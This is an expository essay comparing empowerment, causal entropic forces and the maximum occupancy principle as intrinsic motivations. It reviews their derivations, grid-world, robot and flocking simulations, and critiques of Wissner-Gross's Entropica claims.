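An agent driven by empowerment uses the mix of actions that achieves the channel capacity only to score a state. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent calculates how it could affect the world but does not carry out this mix. It moves to the state with the best score. For example, it could value an upright pole because the pole might fall in many ways, and then spend its time holding the pole still.

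The causal entropic force also depends on hypothetical paths. The maximum occupancy principle instead concerns the entropy of the agent's own behavior, so the agent must keep varying its actions to collect the value it expects.

### The case for each measure

Supporters of empowerment argue that natural selection gives animals very little guidance, because death is drastic feedback that comes too late to help the individual. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that organisms might instead use a local signal that works the same way for every species and needs no specific goal. Sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social rank and a person's money in the bank could all be examples, because each increases what the organism can do.

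Empowerment fits this role better than outcome entropy does, because an animal gains little from variety it cannot use. Salge and colleagues equate death with zero empowerment, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a built-in reason to stay alive. In a separate paper, Salge and colleagues cite research in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better with more empowerment.

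Kiefer argues that death is a problem for path entropy. The maximum occupancy principle usually represents death as a state with no further variety, but a decaying body increases in physical entropy. An agent that wanted entropy of any kind should therefore find death attractive, unless its model already separates the agent from its surroundings. Empowerment does not have this problem, because a dead agent cannot control anything.

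Salge and colleagues describe the 2013 proposal as a possible "proto-empowerment", a simpler and less specific principle that might operate in physics before there are any agents. But they say this depends on deriving maximum entropy production from basic physics, and that nobody has done so.

A strong argument for path entropy is that it is consistent over time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues require that the value of a long path equal the sum of the values of its parts, and that rarer paths be worth more. With a smoothness condition, these requirements lead to entropy. The agent can then use a single Bellman equation to compare lasting benefits with immediate ones. Ordinary empowerment measures results at a chosen horizon, and changing that horizon can reverse the agent's preferences.

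Empowerment also requires someone to decide what the agent senses and how finely. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* objects that these choices build the designer's assumptions into a supposedly neutral motive. The objection is fair, but it also applies to path entropy, which depends on what the modeler counts as an action or a state.

Researchers disagree most sharply about what an agent should do once it has plenty of options. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method only brings the agent to very specific states, and propose adding goals to give it something to do once it gets there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard variety as the purpose of behavior, and object that agents guided by empowerment tend to settle into nearly deterministic routines.

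## What does the maximum occupancy principle change?

The maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, treats varied behavior as the goal, and food and survival as means to it. Most theories of behavior instead assume that animals explore because exploring leads to rewards. In this theory, an animal eats so that it can keep moving, and it stays alive because death would end all variety in its behavior.

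### A bonus for unlikely steps

At each step the agent earns a bonus for doing something improbable and for ending up somewhere improbable. Over an endless future, the *return* from a path is

R = −Σ γ^t [α log π(a_t|s_t) + β log p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)]

Here π is the probability that the policy chooses the action, p is the probability of the state that follows, and γ is the discount factor. The action weight α must be positive, and the state weight β can be zero or more. If both weights are 1, an agent that takes an action with probability 1/4 and reaches a state with probability 1/2 receives a reward of 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The average return is the discounted sum of α times the action entropy plus β times the state entropy.

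Unlike a reward for food, this bonus depends on the agent's own habits. An action that the agent takes at every opportunity earns nothing. The best policy therefore mixes its actions whenever several of them have a future:

π(a|s) = exp{[βH(S′|s, a) + γ⟨V(s′)⟩]/α} / Z(s)

The values V come from the soft Bellman equation described earlier, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one action leads at random to either of two states, another always leads to a third, and all three states have the same value. With both weights at 1, the agent takes the first action two-thirds of the time. If β is zero instead, it takes both actions equally often.

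### Why entropy?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive this measure from four conditions. The gain from a step must depend only on the step's probability, fall as that probability rises, and change smoothly with it. The average gain from a two-step path must also equal the sum of the average gains from each step. They prove that only −k log p, where p is the step's probability and k is positive, meets all four conditions, and the average of that quantity is entropy.

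The last condition, that the gains from each step add up to the gain from the whole path, narrows the choice of gain the most. Suppose an agent stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise reaches a junction with four equally likely exits. With a gain of −log₂ p, the first step is worth 1 bit on average and the second ½ × 2 = 1 bit. Applying the same gain to whole paths also gives an average of 2 bits. A simpler gain such as 1 − p also favors rare events, but it fails the condition because it gives 0.875 when added up step by step and 0.69 when applied to whole paths.

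The condition also excludes empowerment, because mutual information fails it. In the paper's counterexample, an agent lands in one of two states at random and then acts differently in each. Its second action reveals which state it was in, so the whole path contains 1 bit more information than the two steps do separately.

The theorem shows how to measure rare paths for someone who already values them, but it doesn't explain why an animal should value them. It also treats an action and its result as a single event, which amounts to giving α and β the same value. Unequal weights are a later generalization, yet Kiefer points out that most of the experiments set β to zero, so their agents value only the variety of their actions. Setting β to zero makes no difference in a deterministic world, but the theorem doesn't cover that choice in a world with chance.

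### From a force to an agent

The maximum occupancy principle replaces the 2013 theory's force acting on an object with an agent that follows a policy and values each state on the assumption that it will keep following that policy. Path entropy was already additive in 2013, as Kappen's objection showed, but Wissner-Gross and Freer recalculated it from each new state over a fixed horizon. The occupancy principle instead uses an infinite discounted sum, which lets the agent weigh a loss of variety now against a gain much later.

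Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also put most of their agents in danger of losing their options. In the grid worlds, the state includes an energy reserve, and an agent whose energy reaches zero enters an absorbing state where it can only stay put. In open space without such dangers, the best policy would be a random walk.

A rough calculation shows why danger produces purposeful behavior. An agent with nine equally good actions at every step and a discount factor of 0.99 collects 3.17 bits per step, or 317 bits over its whole future. If it walks straight to food for ten steps, with no freedom, it gives up about 30 bits. If it starves on the way, it loses nearly all 317.

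In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) describe causal entropic forces as a special case of this theory with a fixed, finite horizon, where the agent maximizes the entropy of its final state. This description does not match the formula published in 2013, which uses the entropy of whole paths, but it may be close to what some of the simulations computed.

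### Four rooms and a noisy one

The first experiment used a grid of four connected rooms, each five squares by five with food in one corner. The agent could stay still or move in any of eight directions not blocked by a wall. It could hold up to 100 units of energy. Every step used 1 unit, and in the main test a visit to food restored 10.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared three agents over 50,000 steps. The occupancy agent used all four rooms and, unless food was too meager, visited every square. A random walker starved before it got far. The third agent earned a reward for each step it stayed alive, plus a tiny one for food, and spent most of its time near one food source. The researchers made this agent act at random 45 percent of the time to vary its behavior, the rate at which it survived as long as the occupancy agent.

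That comparison favors the occupancy agent because the reward agent's randomness was the same whether it was full or starving. The occupancy agent varied its moves when it had energy to spare and walked directly to food when it didn't. The experiment shows that an agent covers more ground by varying its moves at the right times than by being equally random all the time, but it doesn't rule out that a reward could produce good timing too.

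Occupancy agents with a small energy reserve ate often, while those with a large one mostly ignored the food, even though the reward was the same.

In a variation, every action in one room moved the agent to a random neighboring square. An agent with a positive β is rewarded for state entropy there without doing anything useful. Agents spent more time in the noisy room as β rose, but less as the discount factor rose, because a far-sighted agent accounts for being unable to reach food reliably from there. The theory can therefore predict either attraction to noise or avoidance of it, depending on β and the discount factor, both of which the modeler sets.

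### The cat and the mouse

The next agent was a "mouse" that shared a small arena with a "cat". The cat tended to move toward the mouse, and the mouse died if it was caught. The mouse had a home that the cat could not enter, but the only food was in a far corner, behind an obstacle. One visit to the food refilled the mouse's reserve, which held 15 units in the standard setting.

The mouse often approached the cat and then ran around the obstacle with the cat behind it, which left the food unguarded. About half of its circuits were clockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive did the same, but up to 90 percent of its circuits were clockwise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues counted the circuits over 70 episodes of 500 steps for each food setting, and again matched the two agents' lifetimes.

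We would expect the lopsided count from a reward maximizer, because it takes the better of two routes even when it is only slightly better. The occupancy mouse splits its circuits evenly, which makes it harder to predict and could help it against a cat that learns. The experiment did not test this, because its cat followed a fixed rule.

The occupancy mouse also ran from the cat when its energy reserve was full, but risked capture when it was close to starving.

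### A dancing pole and a walking robot

In the 2013 cart-and-pole experiment, Wissner-Gross and Freer started with a hanging pole, and their force raised it. In the maximum occupancy experiment, the agent "died" if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track, so the pole could never hang down. The agent could push the cart in either direction at one of two strengths, or not push it.

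The occupancy agent kept the pole swinging from side to side while the cart traveled along the track, a behavior the researchers call dancing. An agent rewarded for staying alive held the pole nearly upright, as far as possible from failure. "Causal Entropic Forces" (2013) presented balancing the pole as success, but for the occupancy agent the upright position is one of many it passes through.

The researchers then made pushes on the right half of the track fail at random. Agents with β = 0 avoided that half more as failures became more common. Agents with β = 1 preferred it, most strongly at an intermediate failure rate, and in some settings this preference shortened their lives considerably.

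In a harder test, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic and no reward. An episode ended if the robot's torso left a permitted height range, as it would in a fall. The robot learned to stand, walk, jump and spin. Robots rewarded for staying alive covered much less ground and often barely moved.

When the researchers added an energy reserve and a food source, the occupancy robot went directly to the food and then made irregular excursions away from it. It reached the food sooner than the reward robots. One of the five reward robots often failed to reach the food, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. This experiment is the best evidence that the method works on a complex body, because the robot had to learn its own dynamics instead of working from known equations.

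### Is the comparison with empowerment fair?

Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, reported that empowerment agents kept to a small set of states and actions in a grid world and with a cart and pole. The 2024 paper describes the same pattern. In the four rooms, the empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and its food. With the cart and pole, it kept the pole close to upright.

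The agents differed in how they planned as well as in what they valued. The empowerment agent calculated its options five steps ahead in the rooms and about 0.6 seconds ahead with the pole, then moved greedily to whichever neighboring state scored highest. The occupancy agent planned over an endless future, with a discount factor of 0.99 that put most of the weight on roughly the next hundred steps.

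The short lookahead could easily explain why the empowerment agent stayed in one room, since it can see little of what lies beyond the door in five steps, but it doesn't explain why the agent's behavior lacked variety. An agent that planned far ahead to maximize its total empowerment would still have a best action in almost every state and no reason to take any other. It might therefore visit all four rooms, but probably by a fixed route. Testing such an agent would separate the effect of the short lookahead from the effect of maximizing empowerment. The negative-β approximation to empowerment mentioned earlier would be another useful comparison, but the 2024 paper doesn't include it.

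### When the agent cannot see the food

All these agents knew the complete state of their world. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the theory to an agent that has to guess. The paper adds the agent's beliefs to its state, so the same equation assigns a value to each combination of position, energy and belief.

The environment is a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, a full source has a 20 percent chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20 percent chance of refilling. The agent learns whether a source is full only by standing on it. It can store up to 30 units of energy, and a meal restores 15. β is again zero.

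The researchers compared the occupancy agent with active inference agents, which they designed to avoid running out of energy and to prefer places with clear observations. A parameter d sets how strictly these agents choose the option they rate best.

| | Occupancy | Active inference, d = 0.8 | Active inference, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 | Almost none |
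| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% | 99.8% |

The middle column is the fairest comparison, because at that setting the two kinds of agent lived about equally long and chose their actions with similar randomness. The occupancy agent still traveled more than three times as often as the other agent. It roamed when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less.

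Active inference agents with d at 10 survived for an average of 4,883 steps, far longer than the occupancy agent. The occupancy agent values survival because it allows future variety. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a step 500 moves away counts for less than 1 percent of a step now, so the agent loses little by risking death in the distant future.

The results for active inference also depend on the penalty for death. With no penalty, many agents preferred starvation. The agents' own stated preferences imply a penalty of about 1,382, which made them very cautious. Mylonas and Moreno-Botes chose 100 as a compromise that let the agents both survive and explore, so a different penalty would have changed the contrast. They report that other energy settings and refill rates did not change the overall comparison.

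The test of hidden information is fairly mild. The food sources are eight moves apart, and a source that was full when the agent left has a 51 percent chance of still being full once the agent has crossed the grid, so memory is of little use on the longest trips. In a second version, visits were supposed to deplete the food, but the paper lists the same emptying rate for visited and unvisited sources, which would make this version identical to the first.

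An empowerment agent with a five-step horizon stayed near one source. Its horizon was too short to include reaching the other, and the researchers thought a ten-step horizon would require too much computation.

Roaming also differs from learning, although Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe their agents as curiosity-driven. An agent can have very varied experiences without finding out what it most needs to know. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a five-state world in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works and the others reveal nothing about it. With both weights at 1, every best occupancy policy that depends only on the current state takes the informative action just a third of the time.

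### Kiefer's objection

Kiefer argues that the survival instinct comes from the way the model separates the agent from its surroundings. A decaying body gains physical entropy, so death has zero entropy only in a model that has already made this separation. In Kiefer's view, the separation serves the same function as the explicit preference for staying alive in active inference.

In the preprint, Kiefer wrote without qualification that death should attract an occupancy agent that lacks a "sense of self". In the published version, Kiefer says this is true other things being equal, and acknowledges that death may involve less entropy produced by the agent itself.

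The equations do not reward physical entropy as such. With β at zero, only choices count, and a dead agent makes none. The objection is stronger when β is positive. If the model tracked the remains and they changed unpredictably, a dead agent would keep earning reward for state entropy, and with a large enough β it could earn more than a living one. The experiments with positive β avoid this by making the dead state permanent and unchanging.

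Moreno-Bote and colleagues defend absorbing states without naming Kiefer. They regard these states as limits that a body imposes, such as dehydration or serious injury, and suggest that thirst, pain and fatigue evolved as warnings that such a limit is near. They also argue that an absorbing state differs from a punishment, because an infinite penalty for death would drive an agent as far from danger as possible, while an absorbing state leaves it free to use all the safe paths. This contrast depends on what else the agent is rewarded for, since an agent with both a penalty for death and a bonus for varied actions would also vary its behavior.

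Mylonas and Moreno-Bote cite Kiefer and largely accept Kiefer's point. They write that the treatment of terminal states gives their agents an implicit counterpart to the preference for survival in active inference.

### What the modeler puts in

Rearranging the earlier formula for relative entropy shows how much the list of actions contributes. Suppose that β is zero, every living state offers n actions, and death offers one. The action entropy in a living state is then

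H(A|s) = log n − D

where D is the relative entropy between the agent's policy and an even choice among the n actions. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if it received a reward of log n for each step of life and paid a price for departing from random choice. The theory has no reward function, but in this case the number of actions acts as one. With nine actions, a step of life is worth 3.17 bits, and with five it is worth 2.32.

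Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge a version of this equivalence. Their simulated agent with only a relative-entropy penalty soon died, for the reason given earlier. But the penalty becomes equivalent to their objective if the default policy has the same number of actions in every state, including death. They find it hard to justify a default that includes actions the agent cannot take.

Small changes to the list of actions can have large effects. Duplicating every action adds 1 bit of entropy to each step of life. Useless buttons, like those in the earlier dead-end example, could make death as valuable as life. Even the units used for commands can change the four-legged robot's incentives. Its eight motors accept commands from −1 to 1, so choosing uniformly from that range gives 1 bit of entropy per motor. If the same movements corresponded to commands from −¼ to ¼, the entropy would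 be −1 bit per motor, and the robot would have the incentive to fall described earlier.

Having many possible actions can also make a pointless activity attractive. In what Moreno-Bote and colleagues call the "grand roulette," a gambler at a table with a vast number of possible bets would play forever, because each combination of bets is a new path.

The modeler's choice of actions and absorbing states explains why an occupancy agent avoids death, but its varied behavior while alive comes from the objective. In the main experiments, the reward agents had the same actions and absorbing states as the occupancy agents and also stayed alive, but they did so by hovering near food, holding the pole still and nearly always circling the cat in the same direction.

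## What happens when each member of a group keeps its options open?

In most of the experiments so far, an agent acted alone, and its options depended on walls, food and gravity. In a group, they also depend on where the other agents go. *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (Charlesworth and Turner, 2019) simulates flocks in which every agent follows a rule called *future state maximization*, which is to choose the move that leaves the largest number of distinct future states within reach. Each agent counts only its own future states, whereas the two disks in the 2013 cooperation puzzle probably acted to increase one shared quantity.

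### Forty sensors and five moves

The agents are disks on an endless plane. At each step a disk can move straight ahead by 8, 10 or 12 radii, or turn 15 degrees left or right and move 10 radii. It sees through a ring of 40 sensors, each covering 9 degrees. A sensor reads 1 if other disks fill more than half of its arc and 0 otherwise, so the disk's whole view of the flock is a string of 40 ones and zeros.

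Before moving, the agent works through every sequence of four moves, assuming that all the other disks will continue straight ahead at normal speed. Each first move opens a branch of 156 future positions: 1 after the first step, then 5, 25 and 125. The agent works out what it would see from each position, counts the different views in each branch, and chooses the move whose branch has the most. In a small example with four sensors and two moves, one branch contains the views 1010, 1000, 1000 and 1010, and the other 1010, 1000, 1100 and 1011. The agent chooses the second branch because it has four different views and the first has two. It repeats the whole calculation at the next step.

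Counting paths instead of views would give the agent almost no basis for choosing a move, because it has the same five moves everywhere. The number of different views those paths lead to does vary. For example, a fast step followed by a slow one ends in the same place as two normal steps, so the agent counts the resulting view once. Charlesworth and Turner acknowledge that counting views makes the rule closer to empowerment than to causal path entropy. Because the forecast has no noise, the agent's empowerment would be the logarithm of the number of different views after the last step, but the rule also includes the views along the way.

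### A flock from counting views

Fifty such agents formed a tight flock that moved in one direction. The usual measure of alignment, the *order parameter*, is the length of the average arrow when each agent's direction is drawn as an arrow of length 1. It is 1 if everyone moves the same way and close to 0 if the directions are random. The simulated flock had an order parameter of about 0.98, within 1 percent of a typical value for starlings.

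The simulated flock also resembled starling flocks in density, with roughly half of each agent's sensors filled, a condition called marginal opacity. As in starling flocks, when an agent strayed from the average motion, its neighbors tended to stray the same way, over a distance that grew with the size of the flock.

Agents that seek variety can still move uniformly, because the rule ignores how varied the flock is at present. Charlesworth and Turner argue that nearby agents have the most freedom to rearrange themselves relative to one another. The geometry of the retina supports this. A single disk more than about 25 radii away cannot fill half a sensor, and two disks heading in opposite directions separate by 20 radii per step, so an agent that leaves the flock will soon see nothing. An empty view counts only once, however many positions share it. A similar count explains the flock's density,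 since there are about 138 billion ways to fill 20 of 40 sensors but only about 91,000 ways to fill 4.

Collisions were typically 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control. The model partly builds this in, although Charlesworth and Turner list it among the features that nobody built in. The disks can pass through each other, but when an agent foresees a collision on a branch, it ends the branch there and counts no views beyond it. A collision is therefore much like the pit on the three-by-three board. The model has no comparable rule for cohesion or alignment.

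With a horizon shorter than four steps, agents kept drifting away from the group of 50. If they began too far apart or with very different headings, they broke up into smaller flocks, because none of the futures they examined included the large one. The number of sensors also matters, because with too many, every view is unique, and with too few, the agent can hardly tell one view from another.

Another assumption is how each agent predicts what the others will do. Charlesworth and Turner tested a version where agents expected the rest of the flock to maintain a given alignment. They measured the alignment that resulted, used it as the new expectation, and repeated this until the expected and measured values matched. Expectations that started too high or too low converged on the same value. But when agents expected an alignment below about 0.9, the flock split up.

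Birds probably don't examine hundreds of future positions before each wingbeat, so Charlesworth and Turner trained a neural network to imitate the search, using 10 million decisions from their simulations. The network received the agent's speed, its current view and its previous view, and chose one of the five moves without simulating any future. Agents controlled by the network formed similar flocks, but only when it received the previous view. This result makes the theory more plausible for animals, which would need only a quick habit shaped by evolution, but also harder to test, because an animal with that habit would not be comparing futures.

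### From a count to an entropy

*Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (Devereux and Turner, 2023) replaces the count of distinct views with Shannon entropy, which also depends on how often each view appears in a branch. Suppose one branch shows view A three times and view B once, while another shows each twice. Both contain two views, but their entropies are 0.81 bits and 1 bit, so the agent prefers the second.

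*Environmental path entropy* measures how evenly the views are spread over all the positions in a branch, regardless of the order in which the agent would see them. Despite its name, it is not path entropy in the sense used so far. Kappen's objection does not apply to it, because the variety comes from what the agent sees at each position, not from random kicks of fixed strength.

Fast agents with moderate turning formed aligned flocks like those of birds. Other speeds and turning angles produced groups that rotated as they traveled, or disordered clusters, which Devereux and Turner compare to fish and insects.

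They then added noise to flocks of 250 agents in two ways. *Cognitive noise* affects only an agent's forecast, in which the other agents turn randomly at every step. *Post-decision noise* shifts the agent's actual movement away from its chosen direction by a random angle.

| | Cognitive noise | Post-decision noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at which alignment breaks down | About 45° per step | About 12° per step |
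| Noise at which alignment peaks | About 5° to 7° | About 0.5° |
| Gain in order at the peak, within the largest cluster | About 0.01 | Nearly ten times smaller |

A gain of 0.01 halves the distance from perfect alignment. Devereux and Turner attribute it to more accurate forecasts. The agents do not fly perfectly straight, and several rough estimates put their random turning at about 5 to 11 degrees per step. An agent that expects about that much turning therefore predicts its neighbors better than one that expects none. Devereux and Turner speculate that the tiny gain from post-decision noise occurs because slightly looser flocks let agents see more of the group.

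### Eight agents and two doors

Mann and Garnett use entropy to predict a group's choices without simulating what any member sees. Their *causal entropic principle*, in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, gives every available future path the same probability. They add uncertainty about where the paths are. For example, one of two doors leads to four further options and the other to one, and each door is equally likely to be the one with four.

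If door A is the better one, four of the five final options lie behind it, so each agent chooses A with probability 4/5. If door B is better, the probability is 1/5. Averaging the two cases for N agents, *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* gives the probability that n of them choose A as

P(n) = ½ C(N, n) (4ⁿ + 4^(N−n)) / 5^N

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to pick n agents out of N. With eight agents, the probability that all choose the same door is 17 percent, compared with 0.8 percent if each tossed a coin. An even split has a probability of 5 percent instead of 27 percent.

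Mann and Garnett conclude that sticking together maximizes the group's path entropy, averaged over the two cases. This does not hold if the agents have to choose without knowing which door is better. The path entropy is the entropy of their choices plus 2 bits for each agent who picks the better door. On average four of the eight do so, whatever rule they follow, which contributes 8 bits. The entropy of the choices is highest when each agent tosses a coin, which also gives 8 bits. The total is then 16 bits, compared with about 14.7 for agents who cluster according to the formula. If all the agents knew which door was better, they could reach 18.6 bits. The formula is sound as an observer's forecast when the agents know which door is better and the observer does not.

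In the general version, a branching tree of options lies behind each of the two doors. Each option leads to a random number of further options, and some branches die out. If both trees always survive and extend far enough, the share of final options behind door A is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With eight agents, the number choosing door A is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, so all eight choose the same door with probability 2/9. Agreement is even more likely if a whole tree can die out.

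From this Mann and Garnett derive a rule for a newcomer who sees n_A agents at door A and n_B at door B:

probability of choosing A = (n_A + 1) / (n_A + n_B + 2)

With three agents at A and one at B, the newcomer chooses A two times out of three. This is a form of Weber's law, that animals respond to proportions rather than absolute differences. It is also the standard estimate of a coin's bias after a few tosses, which suggests why copying might help. The others' choices are evidence about what lies behind the doors, unless none of them knows anything.

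Copying can also spread a warning. Suppose each agent has a 10 percent chance of noticing a threat behind one door. An agent alone avoids the threat 55 percent of the time. In a group of eight that follows any member that notices the threat, each agent avoids it 78 percent of the time. The entropic model approaches this figure when trees are very likely to die out. Mann and Garnett see no clear reason why an animal would want entropy, and propose that evolution produced social rules that have the same effect.

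### Chains, cells and wandering walkers

Agents that keep their options open do not always form a moving flock. In *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2019), agents follow the sampled version of the causal entropic force described earlier. Each agent simulates its random walks as if the others were standing still.

Hornischer and colleagues placed 800 agents on a square 80 agent-diameters wide. When the imagined walks covered less than one diameter, the agents stayed scattered. At about 3 diameters they formed short chains, at 5.6 the chains grew into a labyrinth, and at 10 they enclosed roughly hexagonal cells. Patterns began to appear when the walks became about as long as the typical gap between agents. The researchers explain the chains as a way of sharing space. An agent loses room along the chain, where its neighbors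 are, but gains room on either side.

However, chains can form without foresight, as Andrecut's random walkers showed. Every walker eventually joined a cluster, at any density. Andrecut looked for an entropic cause in the variety of arrangements around empty sites. This variety peaked at the density where a cluster first spanned the grid. He took the match as support for his explanation, but it could equally be a by-product of the clustering.

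### Two opposing streams

A different measure of options, empowerment, can break up a flock. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends the water-filling method to agents that interfere with one another. Each agent treats the others' possible actions as noise in its own channel. The program adjusts the agents' hypothetical mixes of actions in turn until no agent can raise its empowerment by changing its own mix. Each agent then acts to raise its own empowerment.

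The researchers applied this to 125 agents that already tended to align with their neighbors. With that tendency alone, the agents soon all moved the same way, with an order close to 1, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent also steered to raise its own empowerment, the order stayed near 0, but the agents settled into two streams moving in opposite directions rather than moving randomly.

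The paper contrasts this with the aligned flocks of future state maximization. The two simulations also differ in many other ways, so the contrast doesn't show that counting states unites a group while empowerment divides it. Charlesworth and Turner's agents see the positions of others and have no built-in alignment. The empowerment agents sense only their own heading, which their neighbors keep pulling toward the average. In a uniform crowd, that pull probably cancels much of an agent's own steering, so alignment reduces its control. The empowerment agents also move in a world that wraps around at the edges, where opposing streams can keep meeting. The researchers did not rerun future state maximization in that world, and they acknowledge that the choice of sensors matters.

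In another run, 99 agents steered to raise the empowerment of a single leader. They aligned with one another, and the leader moved against them.

### What a likeness to real flocks can establish

In the classic flocking model, which Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995, the only rule is that each member turns toward the average direction of its neighbors, with some random error. The group moves in alignment, but this breaks down as the error grows, so the transitions that Devereux and Turner found do not distinguish their theory from this model. Vicsek and Zafeiris note in their review *Collective motion* (2010) that very similar patterns occur in systems of very different origin.

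Charlesworth and Turner reply that such rules assume the alignment they ought to explain. That is a fair objection to Vicsek's rule, but there are other, deeper explanations. *Collective Motion as an Ultimate Effect in Crowded Selfish Herds* derives group motion from animals stuck on the dangerous edge of a herd too crowded to enter, even though the motion lowers the survival of the whole population. In *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, Heins, Millidge, Mann and colleagues (2024) start from a motive that sounds like the opposite of keeping options open, which is to minimize surprise.

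The simulated fish in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* learned to group under each of four intrinsic motivations. All four groups were at least as sociable as real adult fish on a numerical measure. Because all four motivations produced this result, it is weak evidence about which one real fish have.

The option-keeping models have been compared with animal data even less closely. Charlesworth and Turner checked their flock's alignment against a published figure for starlings, and its density and correlations against known features of starling flocks, but did not fit the model to recorded flights. They judged the neural network's imitation by its trajectories. Devereux and Turner found that about half the view was filled, as in some real flocks, but their comparison with fish and insects is visual. Hornischer and colleagues used no animal data. Mann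 and Garnett cite experiments in which insects, fish and people followed Weber's law, but concede that such data support their theory no more than any other that predicts the same rule. Other experiments found sharper responses to the majority, which Mann and Garnett suggest could build up from many small decisions.

The 2019 paper describes a possible origin of flocking and says it did not aim to mimic a particular animal. A University of Warwick press release went further, announcing that the researchers had shown that birds flock "to give them the most future options".

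A stronger test would fit several models to the same recorded flights and compare how well each predicted turns left out of the fitting. The most useful moments would be those when the neighbors' average direction differed from the direction that offered the greatest variety of future views. The 2026 empowerment paper lists fitting its model to flocks and swarms as future work.

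## Is path-entropy maximization a theory of intelligence?

Wissner-Gross has presented causal entropic forces cautiously in the 2013 paper, more boldly in talks and interviews, and commercially in a video for software called Entropica. Nearly all the published evidence comes from the paper, which makes the most cautious claim.

### From a first step to a single equation

Wissner-Gross and Freer wrote in their paper that causal entropic forces might provide a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behavior. Wissner-Gross went further on the day it appeared, in an interview for Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013). He said he and his colleagues viewed the work as "a grand unified theory of intelligence", and admitted that this sounded "perhaps impossibly ambitious".

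In a TEDx talk that November, *A new equation for intelligence*, Wissner-Gross (2013) presented the April paper's formula for the force, F = T∇S_τ, unchanged. According to the transcript, *An equation for intelligence*, he called it the closest thing he had seen to an E = mc² for intelligence. He also argued that the urge to control possible futures comes before intelligence rather than after it.

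The talk draws support from cosmology, Go and robotics, but the cosmological argument is weak. Raphael Bousso and colleagues had used entropy production to estimate how many observers a universe is likely to contain. That estimate can work even if entropy has nothing to do with how observers think, just as the amount of garbage a town produces can indicate its population without explaining how its residents think. Producing entropy also doesn't always keep options open, since a forest fire produces a great deal of entropy but leaves the animals in the forest with fewer options.

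Wissner-Gross also told the science writer Don Monroe that he had reproduced grammar-driven language, according to a 2013 news story reprinted in *Thursday Words* (2021). None of the paper's four simulations involves language.

### Entropica's stocks and ships

The Entropica video, which Wissner-Gross played during the talk, shows the cart and pole and both animal puzzles, then a game of Pong, a social network that the software keeps connected, a fleet of ships and a stock. The narrator begins by saying that Entropica could "earn money trading stocks" without being told to.

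The narrator later specifies that the stock is simulated and range-traded, meaning its price moves up and down between limits. Buying low and selling high is almost always profitable in such a market, because a low price always recovers. Profit also fits the theory, since a richer trader can afford more future portfolios. But in a real market a falling price may keep falling, and the video doesn't show that Entropica could cope with that.

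The ships find the Panama Canal and spread from the Atlantic into the Pacific, much as the particle in Hornischer's thesis left a small room through a narrow passage for a larger one. The narrator suggests uses in logistics and defense, but a shipping company needs a particular cargo to reach a particular port, and keeping many destinations open to the fleet does not deliver that cargo.

In 2013 Inside Science reported that Entropica, a company Wissner-Gross had founded, was exploring uses of causal entropic forces in robotics, economics and defense. It is unclear what became of the company. In May 2026 Wissner-Gross's website described him as founder and managing partner of a firm called Reified. The biography on the site did not mention Entropica, and the list of his publications included no later test of causal entropic forces. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the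 trading or fleet claims either.

Other people tried to build on the idea. *Fractal AI* (2018) proposes a general algorithm inspired by the 2013 paper and tests it on Atari games. Because these experiments use a new algorithm, they cannot show whether Entropica worked as claimed in the video.

### Marcus and Davis against "made up" physics

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernest Davis criticized the theory in the *New Yorker* in 2013. Philip Ball, who had written his own account of the work, first protested and then partly changed his mind. *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013) reports their objections and a reply from Davis.

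One objection was that Wissner-Gross and Freer had made up the physics. Ball had noticed this too, but he answered that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different rule, especially in cosmology and string theory. He said this helps them learn which features of a phenomenon are essential. He thought their rule was well motivated because quantum electrodynamics already adds up contributions from all the paths a photon could take.

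Ball is right that an invented rule can be worth studying, but using it to explain an animal's behavior also requires evidence that the animal follows it. The comparison with photons provides no such evidence, because adding up a photon's paths does not push the photon toward places with more varied paths. Kappen also disputes the rule's consequences, arguing that it produces no force in systems like these.

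Davis attributed part of the disagreement to a difference between disciplines. A physicist may admire a short equation that yields something resembling elementary intelligence. Davis wrote that he and Marcus wanted state-of-the-art explanatory or computational power, and that "we care very little about parsimony". By that standard, the four simulations are toy problems. Engineers could already balance a pole on a cart, and the two puzzles each had only a few moving parts.

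Marcus and Davis also objected to claims that went beyond the evidence, and Ball came to agree with them on this point. After watching the Entropica video, he called it "rather over the top". He thought that showing real animals beside the disks implied that the model explained the animals, and he wondered what use the tool puzzle could be in agriculture, one of the applications the narrator mentions. He still defended the paper as modest and making few claims about real intelligence. That defense is a little generous, because the paper proposes a potentially universal model of adaptive behavior and suggests a new physical definition of wealth.

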